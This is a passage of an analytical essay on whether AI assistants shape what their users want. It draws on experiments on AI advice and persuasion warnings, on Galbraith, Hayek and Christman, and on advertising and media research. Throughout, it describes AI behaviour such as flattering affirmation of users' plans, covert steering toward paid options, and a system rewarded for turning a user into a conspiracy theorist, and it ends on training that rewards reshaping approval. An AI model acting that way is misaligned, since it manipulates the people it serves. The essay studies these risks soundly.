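A newer experiment seems to show the opposite. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants they had a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Before answering, some participants discussed the choice by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

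| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | |

People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 to 1.0 SD, but donations didn't differ significantly. So someone can find an adviser trustworthy and convincing and still do what she was going to do anyway. This is the best evidence for the skeptics among the advice studies. It is also a reason not to read much into ratings of trust, whether they favor AI or count against it.

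The results don't rule out an effect, though. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the effect of AI advice between £10 less and £1 more than no advice. The researchers describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate.

A better reason for caution is that the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. When asked directly how to split the money, ChatGPT-5.5 gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested giving about £37, close to what the human advisers suggested, and it never openly challenged a participant's plan. Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI came to resemble its users by adapting to them. Because the AI gave people hardly anything to resist, the experiment shows little about resistance.

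In the earlier fundraising experiment, an AI instructed to raise money did increase donations. Both experiments measured gifts to charity, so the AI's instructions are a more likely explanation for the difference than a general reluctance to be influenced, although the sums and charities also differed. Similarly, Leib and colleagues (2024), in an earlier experiment cited by Maier and colleagues, found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether an AI or a human had written it.

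The design also made people hard to sway, because everyone with an adviser had to state a preferred split before the conversation. That first answer strongly predicted the final one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants clung to their opinions under the same condition. Someone who asks an assistant how much to give before settling on a figure has less of an initial opinion to hold on to.

Advice can also affect people without changing the average. If an AI tells a generous person that her generosity is wise and a stingy one that he deserves the money, it may make both less likely to reconsider their plans. Participants in this experiment rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether those advisers were human or AI. On the evolutionary account, people check claims against what they already believe, so an adviser who agrees with them attracts the least suspicion. For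 an assistant meant to serve a person's preferences, this reinforcement matters as much as persuasion, because she would have dropped some of those preferences if anybody had questioned them.

### Labels and warnings

If people can resist influence when they notice it, telling them about it should help. Researchers have tried telling people that an AI wrote a message, that the AI is trying to persuade them, and that AI in general can persuade people.

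In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label flattering, and the researchers picked policies on which few people had firm views. Older participants, however, responded somewhat less to the AI label than to the human one.

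The other two studies used live chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had 1,500 UK adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what appeared around the chat window. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or other political topics with an AI that argued against their views. Some first read a few sentences saying that AI models can sound confident, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

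| What people saw | Setting | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "An expert AI model wrote this" | Written argument, US | No detectable change |
| "AI-generated content" label | Chatbot, UK | No detectable change (13.1 points, against 12.6 without it) |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Chatbot, UK | Fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points |
| A general warning that AI can persuade | Chatbot, US | Fell by about 46% |
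| The general warning, plus which side the AI would argue | Chatbot, US | No better than the general warning alone |

The chatbot label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. Between 98 and 99% of participants in every group knew this, and 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking with an AI. The rule may have other benefits, but it is unlikely to make chatbots less persuasive.

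People who learned that the chatbot had an aim argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label (3.4 against 3.0). The chatbot's persuasive effect was smaller on all 60 policies. This supports the idea of vigilance, since people became harder to persuade when they learned that the speaker had an interest. It also shows that they hadn't been on guard before, though they knew they were talking about politics with a machine sent by a campaign. The remaining effect of 6.3 points is about what a 200-word written argument achieved in the earlier UK study, so the warning removed roughly the chatbot's advantage over written text.

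The American result's headline figure of 48%, which combines both kinds of warning, needs caution. The warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, against an average shift of 8.4 points without them, which looks closer to a quarter than a half. That comparison isn't quite fair because the two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is itself very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). The warnings clearly helped, but how much is less clear. The study hasn't been peer reviewed yet. Encouragingly, the warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so Orchinik and Rand think its protection may be fairly specific to political persuasion.

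Warnings have done less in other settings. In the eBook experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced the share choosing a sponsored book. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not change its effect on their views. Warned participants in the conspiracy study lowered their belief nearly as much as unwarned ones. These studies used different warnings, so the comparison is loose, but warnings may work better when people can think of the other side's case themselves, as they often can on an issue like housing. Someone choosing among unfamiliar thrillers may know that the chatbot is selling something and still have no idea which book is better.

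All of these people read their warning just before a single conversation. A regular user would see it every day, and the researchers who tested the disclosure of aims expect that people may get used to it. People also wouldn't want to discount everything an assistant told them, since most of it is useful.

Disclosing an AI's aim is also possible only if it has one. The researchers could show participants the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. But the AI-written history summaries that slightly moved readers' opinions came from a model with no instruction to favor a side. When Dana's assistant happens to mention a hotel's noise before its location, it may have no hidden purpose either. Even if its maker published every instruction it has given the assistant, Dana would find nothing in them about hotels.

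## The argument that other people already shape all our preferences

The arguments so far have been about whether an assistant can change what people want by much. A skeptic can grant that it can and still see nothing to worry about, because parents, friends, teachers and advertisers have always changed what people want. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Other people form nearly all of a person's preferences.
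2. We still treat those preferences as the person's own and worth serving.
3. An assistant is one more influence of the same kind.
4. Therefore, an assistant's influence on preferences raises no new problem.

Alignment researchers can hardly object to the claim that other people form our preferences, because their own case depends on it. Kanwal and Tran cite the sociologist Gabriel de Tarde, who thought that desires spread by imitation, and research on social networks, which finds that the people someone meets affect what she wants. They conclude that developers should govern how AI systems shape preferences, whereas the skeptic concludes from the same facts that nobody needs to.

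### Galbraith and Hayek

Economists had a similar argument about advertising in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the usual reason for producing ever more goods, which was that people wanted them. He argued that a want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it and, above all, is not created by the process that satisfies it.

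John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots or orange squash. Galbraith thought we should applaud anyone who finds the man these goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

Galbraith thought that production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbors have and want it too, and producers deliberately create wants by advertising. He called this the dependence effect. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so Galbraith took the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it creates are not very urgent. If production keeps creating the wants it satisfies, a society that produces more may be no better off than one that produces less.

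Galbraith accepted that wants with bizarre or even immoral origins can be worth satisfying. He objected to the circular argument in which a producer justifies its work by pointing to a want that it created. Econlib, an economics website, points out that many readers liked his book because they took it for an attack on showy consumption.

The system that converts Bob in the first section's example has the same circularity. Over ten steps, it gains 800 points by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and would gain none by leaving him alone. All its reward comes from satisfying a want that it gave him.

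Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in a 1961 essay, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people wouldn't want most of the things they do if nobody produced them. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he denied that learned wants are therefore less important. Nobody wanted literature before somebody had written some, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to create such tastes on purpose. If Galbraith were right, a pupil's love of poetry would have no value because a teacher caused it.

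Consumer goods provide newer examples. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, saying in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until you show it to them. Apple created the demand for iPhones by making them, but few owners would say their phones are unimportant to them for that reason.

Literature is a good counterexample even to Galbraith's narrower claim about the circle, since writers both create and satisfy the want for books. Some of his worry still holds, though. A teacher chooses Austen because she thinks reading Austen will make her pupils better off, but the system's training favors converting Bob because he is easier to please afterward, whether or not he is better off. Most advertisers probably fall somewhere in between.

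Hayek's reply also depends on no single producer determining what people want, and a skeptic who borrows his argument has to meet that condition. He accused Galbraith of treating the claim that wants depend on production as if it showed that producers determine them. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success depends on what its rivals do and on other influences. Producers together create only part of the environment in which people form their tastes, and each consumer can still choose among everything on offer. Galbraith's later editions put total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, but that figure measures producers' effort and doesn't show that any one of them determines what consumers want.

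Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, but he didn't think this likely. Even if each consumer heard from only one producer, he expected the example of other consumers to offset the harm soon. Whether an assistant could determine what people want in this way depends on how its influence compares with that of friends, media and advertisers, which the next section discusses.

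### Shaped preferences that we discount

Hayek showed that a preference can matter even though somebody else caused it. To conclude that AI influence raises no problem, the skeptic needs the stronger claim that the way they caused it never matters. Ordinary practice contradicts this. A court can cancel a contract if the seller lied to get the buyer to sign it. It can set aside a will for undue influence if a dying man changed it under pressure from the nurse he depended on. Some countries restrict advertising aimed at small children, who may not understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something.

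Kanwal and Tran give further cases. Public health officials try to change people's wish to smoke, partly because misinformation and addiction helped to produce it. Specialists in medical ethics distinguish a patient's own preferences from those that result from coercion or illness. Feminist scholars argue that unequal power shapes what women want in matters such as work and care, so we can't always take those wants at face value. People also approve of much deliberate shaping of preferences. Aristotle thought that moral education should train people's desires by habit, and modern schools still try to instill fairness and tolerance. So we can't decide whether a preference counts just by knowing that somebody set out to change it.

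*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) accordingly separates permissible changes in a person's preferences from outright manipulation. If the skeptic accepts a distinction like this, the premise becomes that we treat shaped preferences as the person's own unless they arose in certain unacceptable ways. This is much more plausible, but for the argument to work, the skeptic now has to add that assistants don't influence people in those ways, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

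Carroll and colleagues show why we can't recognize unacceptable influence by comparing a person's preferences before and after. They note that the influence can even seem desirable if we change the story about Bob but keep the mathematics the same. Suppose that Bob hates opera, a friend drags him to one, and from then on he always wants to go. The scores could be the same as with the conspiracy content, but few people would say that the friend had wronged him. The scores don't measure what Bob comes to want or how he comes to want it, which is where the two cases differ.

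### Would she reject it if she knew how it arose?

The philosopher John Christman developed the best-known test that looks at how a preference arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) starts from the observation that no one is self-made and asks which of the preferences that others helped to form still belong to the person. He argues that it isn't enough to check whether her desires fit together, because brainwashers could give someone a coherent set of desires and she might go on to build a coherent life around them. Nor is it enough to check that she is free to do what she likes, because hypnosis can make a person want to do something without restricting what she can do.

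Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed. In simpler words, a desire is a person's own if:

- she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

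Christman later revised this. In the 2009 version, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*, a trait is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after considering at length how she acquired it. Not being alienated means that she could still accept the trait as part of the story of her life. The two versions can give different verdicts. Suppose Dana's parents made her practice the piano, she fought them every day, and she now loves playing. The 1991 version seems to count against her love of the piano being her own, because she resisted its development, but it is her own under the 2009 version. The 2009 verdict is surely better.

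Christman meant the 2009 version for basic values and commitments, so it is cumbersome to apply to small choices. But both versions suggest a simpler question we can ask about nearly any preference: would the person reject it if they learned how it arose? Suppose Dana is choosing between three hotels and comes to prefer the Garden.

If a friend recommended the Garden because he slept well there, Dana loses nothing by learning the whole story, most of which she probably knew already. Her preference for the Garden is her own, although she wouldn't have had it without him.

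If she read about the Garden in a travel blog and then learns that the hotel paid for the article, she may well lose interest. But she may keep her preference if she has also seen in the photographs that the rooms face a courtyard. The eBook experiment came close to testing this. After participants learned which books were sponsored, about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up.

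By Christman's test, most of these preferences were the participants' own, even though a chatbot had steered them. But people might have reacted differently if they had learned how the chatbot played down the competing books. They also had no chance to go back and pick another book.

If an assistant suggested the Garden, the answer depends on why. If Dana had mentioned that noise keeps her awake, the case is like the friend's recommendation. If the hotel pays the assistant's developer for bookings, the case is like the travel blog. But suppose the assistant happened to ask about noise before location, and she would have preferred the Old Town if it had asked about location first. Nobody lied to her or stood to gain. She might not mind, since a friend's first question could have had the same effect. Or she might feel that she has no more reason to book the Garden than the Old Town.

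Dana is unlikely to find any of this out, though. A friend can usually say why he recommended a hotel, and a blogger knows who paid her, but perhaps nobody can say why an assistant asked about noise first. Dana can't judge how a preference arose if nobody can tell her, and finding out is even harder if the preference grew out of a year of small suggestions.

The verdict in each of these cases doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine influenced Dana. This supports the skeptic's claim that an assistant is a familiar kind of influence, but not the claim that we can therefore stop asking how she came to want the Garden.

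### Objections to the test

Christman himself acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a test based on self-reflection appears to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Dana, for example, may sincerely believe that she chose the hotel for its courtyard, when the order of the assistant's questions influenced her more.

A person's answer may also depend on how we describe the history to her. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favor a medical treatment more if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Dana could hear that the hotel "paid for the recommendation" or that it "helps to fund a free service". Both might be true, and she might reject her preference after hearing one but keep it after hearing the other. Christman's 2009 conditions require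 an adequate description and undistorted reflection, but somebody must still judge which description is adequate.

The influence may also have changed the person judging it. If Alice learned how her assistant had made her content with fast food, she might well be grateful, and her present thinking could be entirely rational. Christman raised this problem for a rival proposal, which counts a preference as a person's own if it survives her learning where it came from. He objected that severe conditioning could control even her response to learning this. His requirement that nothing inhibit her reflection is meant to exclude such cases. It works well for hypnosis, but it is much less clear whether months of gentle reassurance inhibit reflection.

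Quante finds the same gap in the 2009 version. When we imagine a person reflecting on her past, we need a standard for how she would judge it. If we use her own outlook, our standard includes whatever the influence did to that outlook. If we use assumptions that seem generally reasonable, the result no longer depends on who she is, but Christman wanted a test of whether a preference is her own.

Quante also thinks the test is too lenient. By Christman's standard, only deep alienation counts against a preference, so most commercial manipulation would pass. If Dana learned that the hotel had paid for the recommendation she received, she would be annoyed, but she would hardly feel that a weekend at the Garden had no place in her life story.

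Mele noticed that the 1991 version is lenient in a different way. It requires a person to have been rational while the desire developed, but not afterward, so someone who formed a desire sensibly and has since lost the ability to reconsider it would still count as autonomous. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require the person to be rational in the present.

The obvious alternative is an objective test, in which experts list the processes that make a preference not a person's own. Christman rejects this test, arguing that for any process on the list, we can imagine a person who wants it used on her. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes has a preference caused by hypnosis, but it seems as much her own as any other.

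We could also ask people in advance which influences they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* discusses "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about what may alter one's preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that an ideal recommender system would respect them. Dana might welcome suggestions about travel but want nobody to influence her politics. This solves the problem with Alice, because she would be judging the influence before it changed her. But people are bad judges of changes they haven't been through yet. Many schoolchildren would veto Jane Austen, and Bob would have vetoed the opera.

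Quante proposes dropping the list of conditions and treating people's preferences as their own by default, unless someone gives a good reason for doubt. This matches how we treat each other, and it suits the skeptic, since an assistant's users would get the same presumption as everyone else. But it relies on someone being able to raise the doubt. The buyer's lawyer can find out that the seller lied, but if an assistant has nudged a million people toward comfort and status, none of them may ever suspect it.

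### Not new and not bad

The skeptic's conclusion that AI influence raises no new problem can mean either that the influence isn't new or that it isn't a problem. The evidence that people have always shaped each other's preferences supports only the first claim. Fraud and flattery are very old, but that doesn't justify them. Conversely, an AI that talked large numbers of people out of a conspiracy theory in individual conversations would be new and might well be good.

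Even if AI influence is not new, that fact matters, because societies have had time to learn how to deal with old problems. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, accepts that existing law is enough in some cases. Prosecutors can charge scammers who use an AI to write their emails just as if the scammers had written the emails themselves. A skeptic could say the same of a chatbot that hides its sponsors, since a rule requiring people to disclose paid endorsements could cover it with little change.

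Philosophers disagree about how strong this argument is. Klenk (2025), in a chapter for an encyclopedia of applied ethics, lists privacy, bias and responsibility among the familiar concerns that generative AI can worsen or ease. He puts influence, persuasion and manipulation in a separate group of questions that arise specifically from AI's ability to imitate people. This classification is a judgment rather than a finding, and a skeptic can dispute it.

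The skeptic also argues from consistency. If Dana may take a friend's advice about hotels without examining it, it seems arbitrary to require her to examine the same advice when an AI assistant gives it. Friends also ask leading questions, flatter us and forget to mention things. If our preferences are still our own when friends do this, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be when a machine does. Some researchers who worry about AI also use the human standard. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth, and holds that, for the purpose of reducing risk, the question is whether an AI's behavior would count as deceptive in a human.

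Tarsney argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than we apply to people, partly because we usually think of deception as involving an intention to deceive. It is controversial whether an AI has intentions at all, and a campaign's chatbot may mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing. If we applied the human rule to AI unchanged, it would protect people much less, because an AI could mislead them freely as long as nobody meant it to.

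Tarsney's other main reason is that he doubts the conditions that make mild deception tolerable among people hold for AI. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident that her client is innocent, and a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. This does limited harm because we expect it and allow for it, and because people are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words. AI, however, can produce personalized messages in enormous quantities and may become much better at persuasion than we are. Tarsney also expects people to rely on assistants the way he relies on navigation apps, which he trusts so blindly that they could easily route him past particular billboards or restaurants.

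If he is right about those facts, the standard we already use implies a stricter rule for AI. We restrict advertising to small children more than advertising to adults because children are less able to allow for it, and few people call that arbitrary. Tarsney also cites practical reasons from Owain Evans and colleagues, who suggest that a strict rule may be easier to enforce on AI systems than on people, and that an AI's freedom to lie may matter less than a person's.

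Tarsney's own standard is that a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. The standard doesn't depend on whether anybody meant to mislead her, whether she noticed, or how she views her history. If Dana would have endorsed the Garden after reading everything about the three hotels, an assistant that steers her to the Station has manipulated her.

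This answers the objection about Alice better than Christman's test does, because it requires more than being content with the result. It also differs from tests that look only at the method of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as harmful in itself because it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. By that standard, an assistant that lied to get Dana into the Garden has harmed her even if she would have picked it with full information. By Tarsney's standard, the assistant has deceived her but not manipulated her choice.

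Tarsney's standard helps least with the preferences an assistant is most likely to shape. Dana, for example, hasn't decided what matters most to her in a hotel. If she spent a week reading every review ever written, she might choose the Garden or the Old Town, depending on which reviews she read first. If reflection wouldn't lead her to one particular choice, we can't say that the assistant moved her away from it.

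Hayek would have asked how anyone planned to use such tests. He feared that Galbraith had given governments an excuse to spend people's income on purposes that officials preferred. Tarsney shares some of this caution. He rejects standards based on what is objectively good for people, because they would allow an AI to exaggerate the benefits of exercise for the user's own sake. He would have other AI systems add missing context to potentially misleading messages in marketing or politics, rather than have the messages banned. Similarly, if it was unclear whether Dana's new taste for expensive hotels was really her own, an assistant could tell her what she used to book and let her decide.

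The skeptic can still make a stronger version of the consistency objection. Tarsney's reasons all concern features that an influence might have, such as scale, skill, and the trust people place in it. A television network with no competitors could have some of these features, and a small chatbot that recommends recipes might have none. A consistent standard would therefore apply to anything with those features, human or not, and being an AI would be at most a rough sign that an adviser has them.

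## How an assistant's influence compares with that of friends, media and advertisers

Skeptics assume that an assistant is one more influence of the same kind as friends, media and advertisers. This is partly a claim about size, and researchers have measured several of the familiar influences well enough to compare them. Television advertising has less effect than its cost suggests, and a slanted news channel has more than campaign experiments would suggest.

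### Advertising

American companies spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of such advertising on sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Companies advertise most where they expect to sell most, so a simple comparison would attribute to the ads some purchases that people would have made anyway. To avoid this, the study used variation in how airtime is sold. Stations sell up to 80% of it well in advance, and the leftover slots vary by region and week. After adjusting for stores, seasons and national trends, the study treated the remaining differences in advertising as close to accidental.

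Shapiro and colleagues report advertising elasticities, the percentage by which present and future sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell 1 to 2% more. Two-thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had found elasticities above 0.15, which would mean a gain of over 10%, perhaps because journals are more likely to publish large effects. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that more than 80% of the brands lost money on the ads they ran in a given week.

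Shoppers already know most of these brands, much as voters already know the presidential candidates, so the figures are weak evidence about new products. They are also averages, which even large advertisers have trouble measuring. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 field experiments with online ads, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a company can't tell a campaign that lost half its cost from one that made a 50% profit.

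Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, an earlier version of the paper, explain the difficulty with a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and half of every sale is profit. To earn a 25% return, it must raise sales by 35 cents per person, which is 5% of the $7 that the average customer spends in that period. But most customers buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. With $N$ people in each group, the expected test statistic is

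$$t = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}} \times \frac{0.35}{75}$$

Researchers usually want a test statistic of about 2 before they call an effect significant. With a million people in each group the statistic is 3.3, but with a hundred thousand it is only 1.0. An experiment on 200,000 people, split evenly, would therefore probably fail to detect the effect of a very profitable campaign.

An influence can matter even when experiments can't detect it, so a failure to detect it is poor evidence for the skeptics' claim that it is weak. If an assistant's suggestions raised a hotel chain's sales by 5%, the increase would be valuable to the chain, but an experiment the size of Kalla's, with 3,160 people, would have almost no chance of detecting it. Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't wouldn't solve the problem, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

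The eBook experiment offers the fairest comparison between ads and assistants, because any participant could have been given either one. Listing sponsored books first on a search page, as ordinary online ads do, hardly changed what people picked. Nearly three times as many people picked a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page.

### A news channel and a song chart

People choose a news channel and come back to it, as they do with an assistant, whereas television ads interrupt them. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in 20% of American towns added the conservative Fox News Channel. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without it. After allowing for other differences between the towns, which ones got the channel seems to have been largely a matter of chance. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7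 percentage points more in the towns that had it than in those that didn't.

The researchers estimate that the channel convinced 3 to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because it depends on how many people count as viewers. If the channel added half a percentage point to the Republican vote, and half of the voters would have voted Republican anyway, the formula in the first section gives a persuasion rate of 5% for an audience of 20% and 25% for an audience of 4%. Their later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline estimate of 4 to 8%.

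Even 3% is about ten times the persuasion rate for campaign contact near a general election. The comparison somewhat overstates Fox News's relative influence, since some viewers had years to watch it, while the campaign experiments tested one more visit or mailer. But an assistant's users also have years to use it. *Bias in Cable News* uses a different source of chance variation, the channel's position in the cable lineup, which affects how much people watch. Where the position led people to watch Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points.

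Many people spend longer than that with an assistant, though most of what they ask has nothing to do with political parties. A skeptic who says an assistant's influence is nothing special can therefore compare it to a familiar influence that is fairly large, but can't then call such influence weak.

Friends are harder to study because people choose friends who resemble them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured the influence of strangers instead in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On a website they built, 14,341 people downloaded songs they had never heard of, and some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen. The stronger this social influence was, the more the downloads concentrated on a few hits and the harder the hits were to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest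 could do either.

People's choices among decent songs depended heavily on what strangers had happened to pick earlier. Dana's choice among three hotels is similar, since none of them is bad. Peer influence of this kind is strong where preferences are weak, and it works even when no one makes an argument or tries to persuade.

### Pushes that cancel and pushes that add up

Unlike a friend, a single AI model talks to a huge number of people. A person's friends influence them in different directions, and many of those influences cancel out.

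Suppose a traveler's interest in comfort is a number from 0 to 100, and she gets 100 pushes of 0.1 points each. If the pushes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, their total has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ point, so about two-thirds of the time she would end up within a point of where she started. If all 100 pushes go in the same direction, she moves 10 points.

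Most people's situation lies somewhere in between, depending on how many independent sources they hear from. Suppose that $n$ pushes of size $s$ come equally from $k$ sources. Each source always pushes the same way, but which way is random. Then

$$\text{typical total} = \frac{n s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| Independent sources | Pushes from each | Typical total (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
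| 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

These totals assume that no effect fades between pushes and that the hundredth push works as well as the first, so they are upper limits for real people.

A skeptic can point out that friends are not 100 independent sources either. They share tastes and watch the same channels, and the participants in the music experiment copied each other. A child who grows up among devout parents, teachers and neighbors may have something close to one source on religion. One-sided influence is therefore not new, but an assistant could change how many people are influenced mostly by one source.

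It also matters whether an assistant pushes the same way each time, because slants that vary from one answer to the next might cancel out. In the study of value priorities by Rahman and colleagues, unscripted conversations with three different AIs moved people the same way on average, which random pushes would not have done. Rahman and colleagues also cite audits in which the values that commercial models express resemble those of Western, educated and rich populations, even when the auditors translate or rephrase the questions.

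But that shift had almost vanished by the next task, so 100 such conversations might have no cumulative effect. To affect a decision, an assistant would have to repeat the push before it faded or make it while the person was deciding.

Personalization makes an assistant's influence harder to measure. When CITP turned on ChatGPT's memory, the answers leaned slightly toward each user's own party. Such answers would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so the effects would mostly cancel across the country. A researcher who looked only at average public opinion would find almost no change, even if each user's preferences, which the assistant has to serve, were being pushed steadily in one direction.

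A push too small for any individual to notice can still shift average opinion if everyone gets the same one. If a million people each get a 0.1-point push from a friend, in random directions, the pushes mostly cancel and average opinion moves by about a ten-thousandth of a point. If one model pushes all of them 0.1 points in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.1, which could decide a very close referendum.

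Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on any single shift a system causes in a person's preferences and a budget for the total shift over a period. They measure both against how the person's preferences would have developed under some comparison policy. Dana's example shows why the cap alone would not be enough. A cap of 0.2 points would allow all 100 pushes, but a budget of 5 points would stop them halfway if they went in the same direction. The hard part is choosing the comparison, since nobody knows what Dana would have come to like without an assistant.

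### Advice at the moment of choice

Television ads usually reach people long before they buy. Shapiro and colleagues treat the effect of advertising as a stock that shrinks by a fixed proportion each week. If 90% carried over from one week to the next, an ad that ran ten weeks before a purchase would have about a third of its original effect ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). When someone asks an assistant about hotels a minute before booking one, the effect of the answer has almost no time to fade.

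Waiters, shop assistants and supermarket displays also reach people at the moment of choice, and advertisers pay search engines to do the same. But being present at that moment doesn't guarantee influence. The neutral chatbot in the eBook experiment was there when people chose, and it didn't significantly change which books they picked. Advice given at the moment of choice has no time to be forgotten, but it still has to favor an option to sway people toward it.

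Having the same adviser present for many kinds of choices is less familiar. A shoe salesman is there when Dana buys shoes, but he knows nothing about her pension. The same assistant can be there when she chooses shoes, a pension or a hotel, and when she decides how to vote on a ballot measure. An experiment could test how much timing matters by giving people identical advice either just before a choice or a week earlier, but none of the studies described here did so.

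### Trust, conversation and cost

The skeptic's premise looks strongest when an assistant is compared with friends, doctors and spouses, because people trust them and can talk with them. *Risks from AI persuasion*, which compared an AI companion to a charismatic spouse, accepted much the same point.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI relationships could still change persuasion, because a company could use them to sell things. Celebrities already use their appeal to sell products, but they can't record a separate advertisement for every fan. A virtual partner could answer a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that pays for the mention. The paper's example of how attached people get is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created. According to an in-house study, its conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for text conversations between people.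 The figure doesn't show whether people do what Xiaoice suggests.

There is little evidence that trust makes each answer more influential. People give more weight to advisers they think well of (see the section on how people resist advice). But in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers and donated no more or less as a result. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their AI, including how much they trusted it, did not predict how far their values shifted. Trust may matter mainly because it makes people more likely to use the assistant again.

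An AI persuades better when it can reply to people, but its lead over human persuaders comes mostly from how much it can write (see the section on what experiments show). Hackenburg and colleagues also report that this lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more), and people tend to ask assistants about things they know little about.

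An assistant differs more clearly from friends and salespeople in cost. The canvassers in that study earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. An online ad usually costs less than two cents to show, but it can't hold a conversation. The cost of an AI conversation is probably much closer to the ad's, and the conversation works at least as well as a canvasser's.

Low cost makes tiny effects worth pursuing. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad costs half a cent and each sale brings in $30 of profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. No canvassing firm could stay in business at that rate. A developer that lets hotels pay for a favorable sentence in an answer would have almost no extra cost, so it could profit from a still smaller effect, even one far too small for anyone outside the company to detect. Advertising already works this way, and an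 assistant would extend it to something that looks like personal advice.

### Training on approval that the assistant has shaped

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. If those answers also change how people rate, the training can reward the change.

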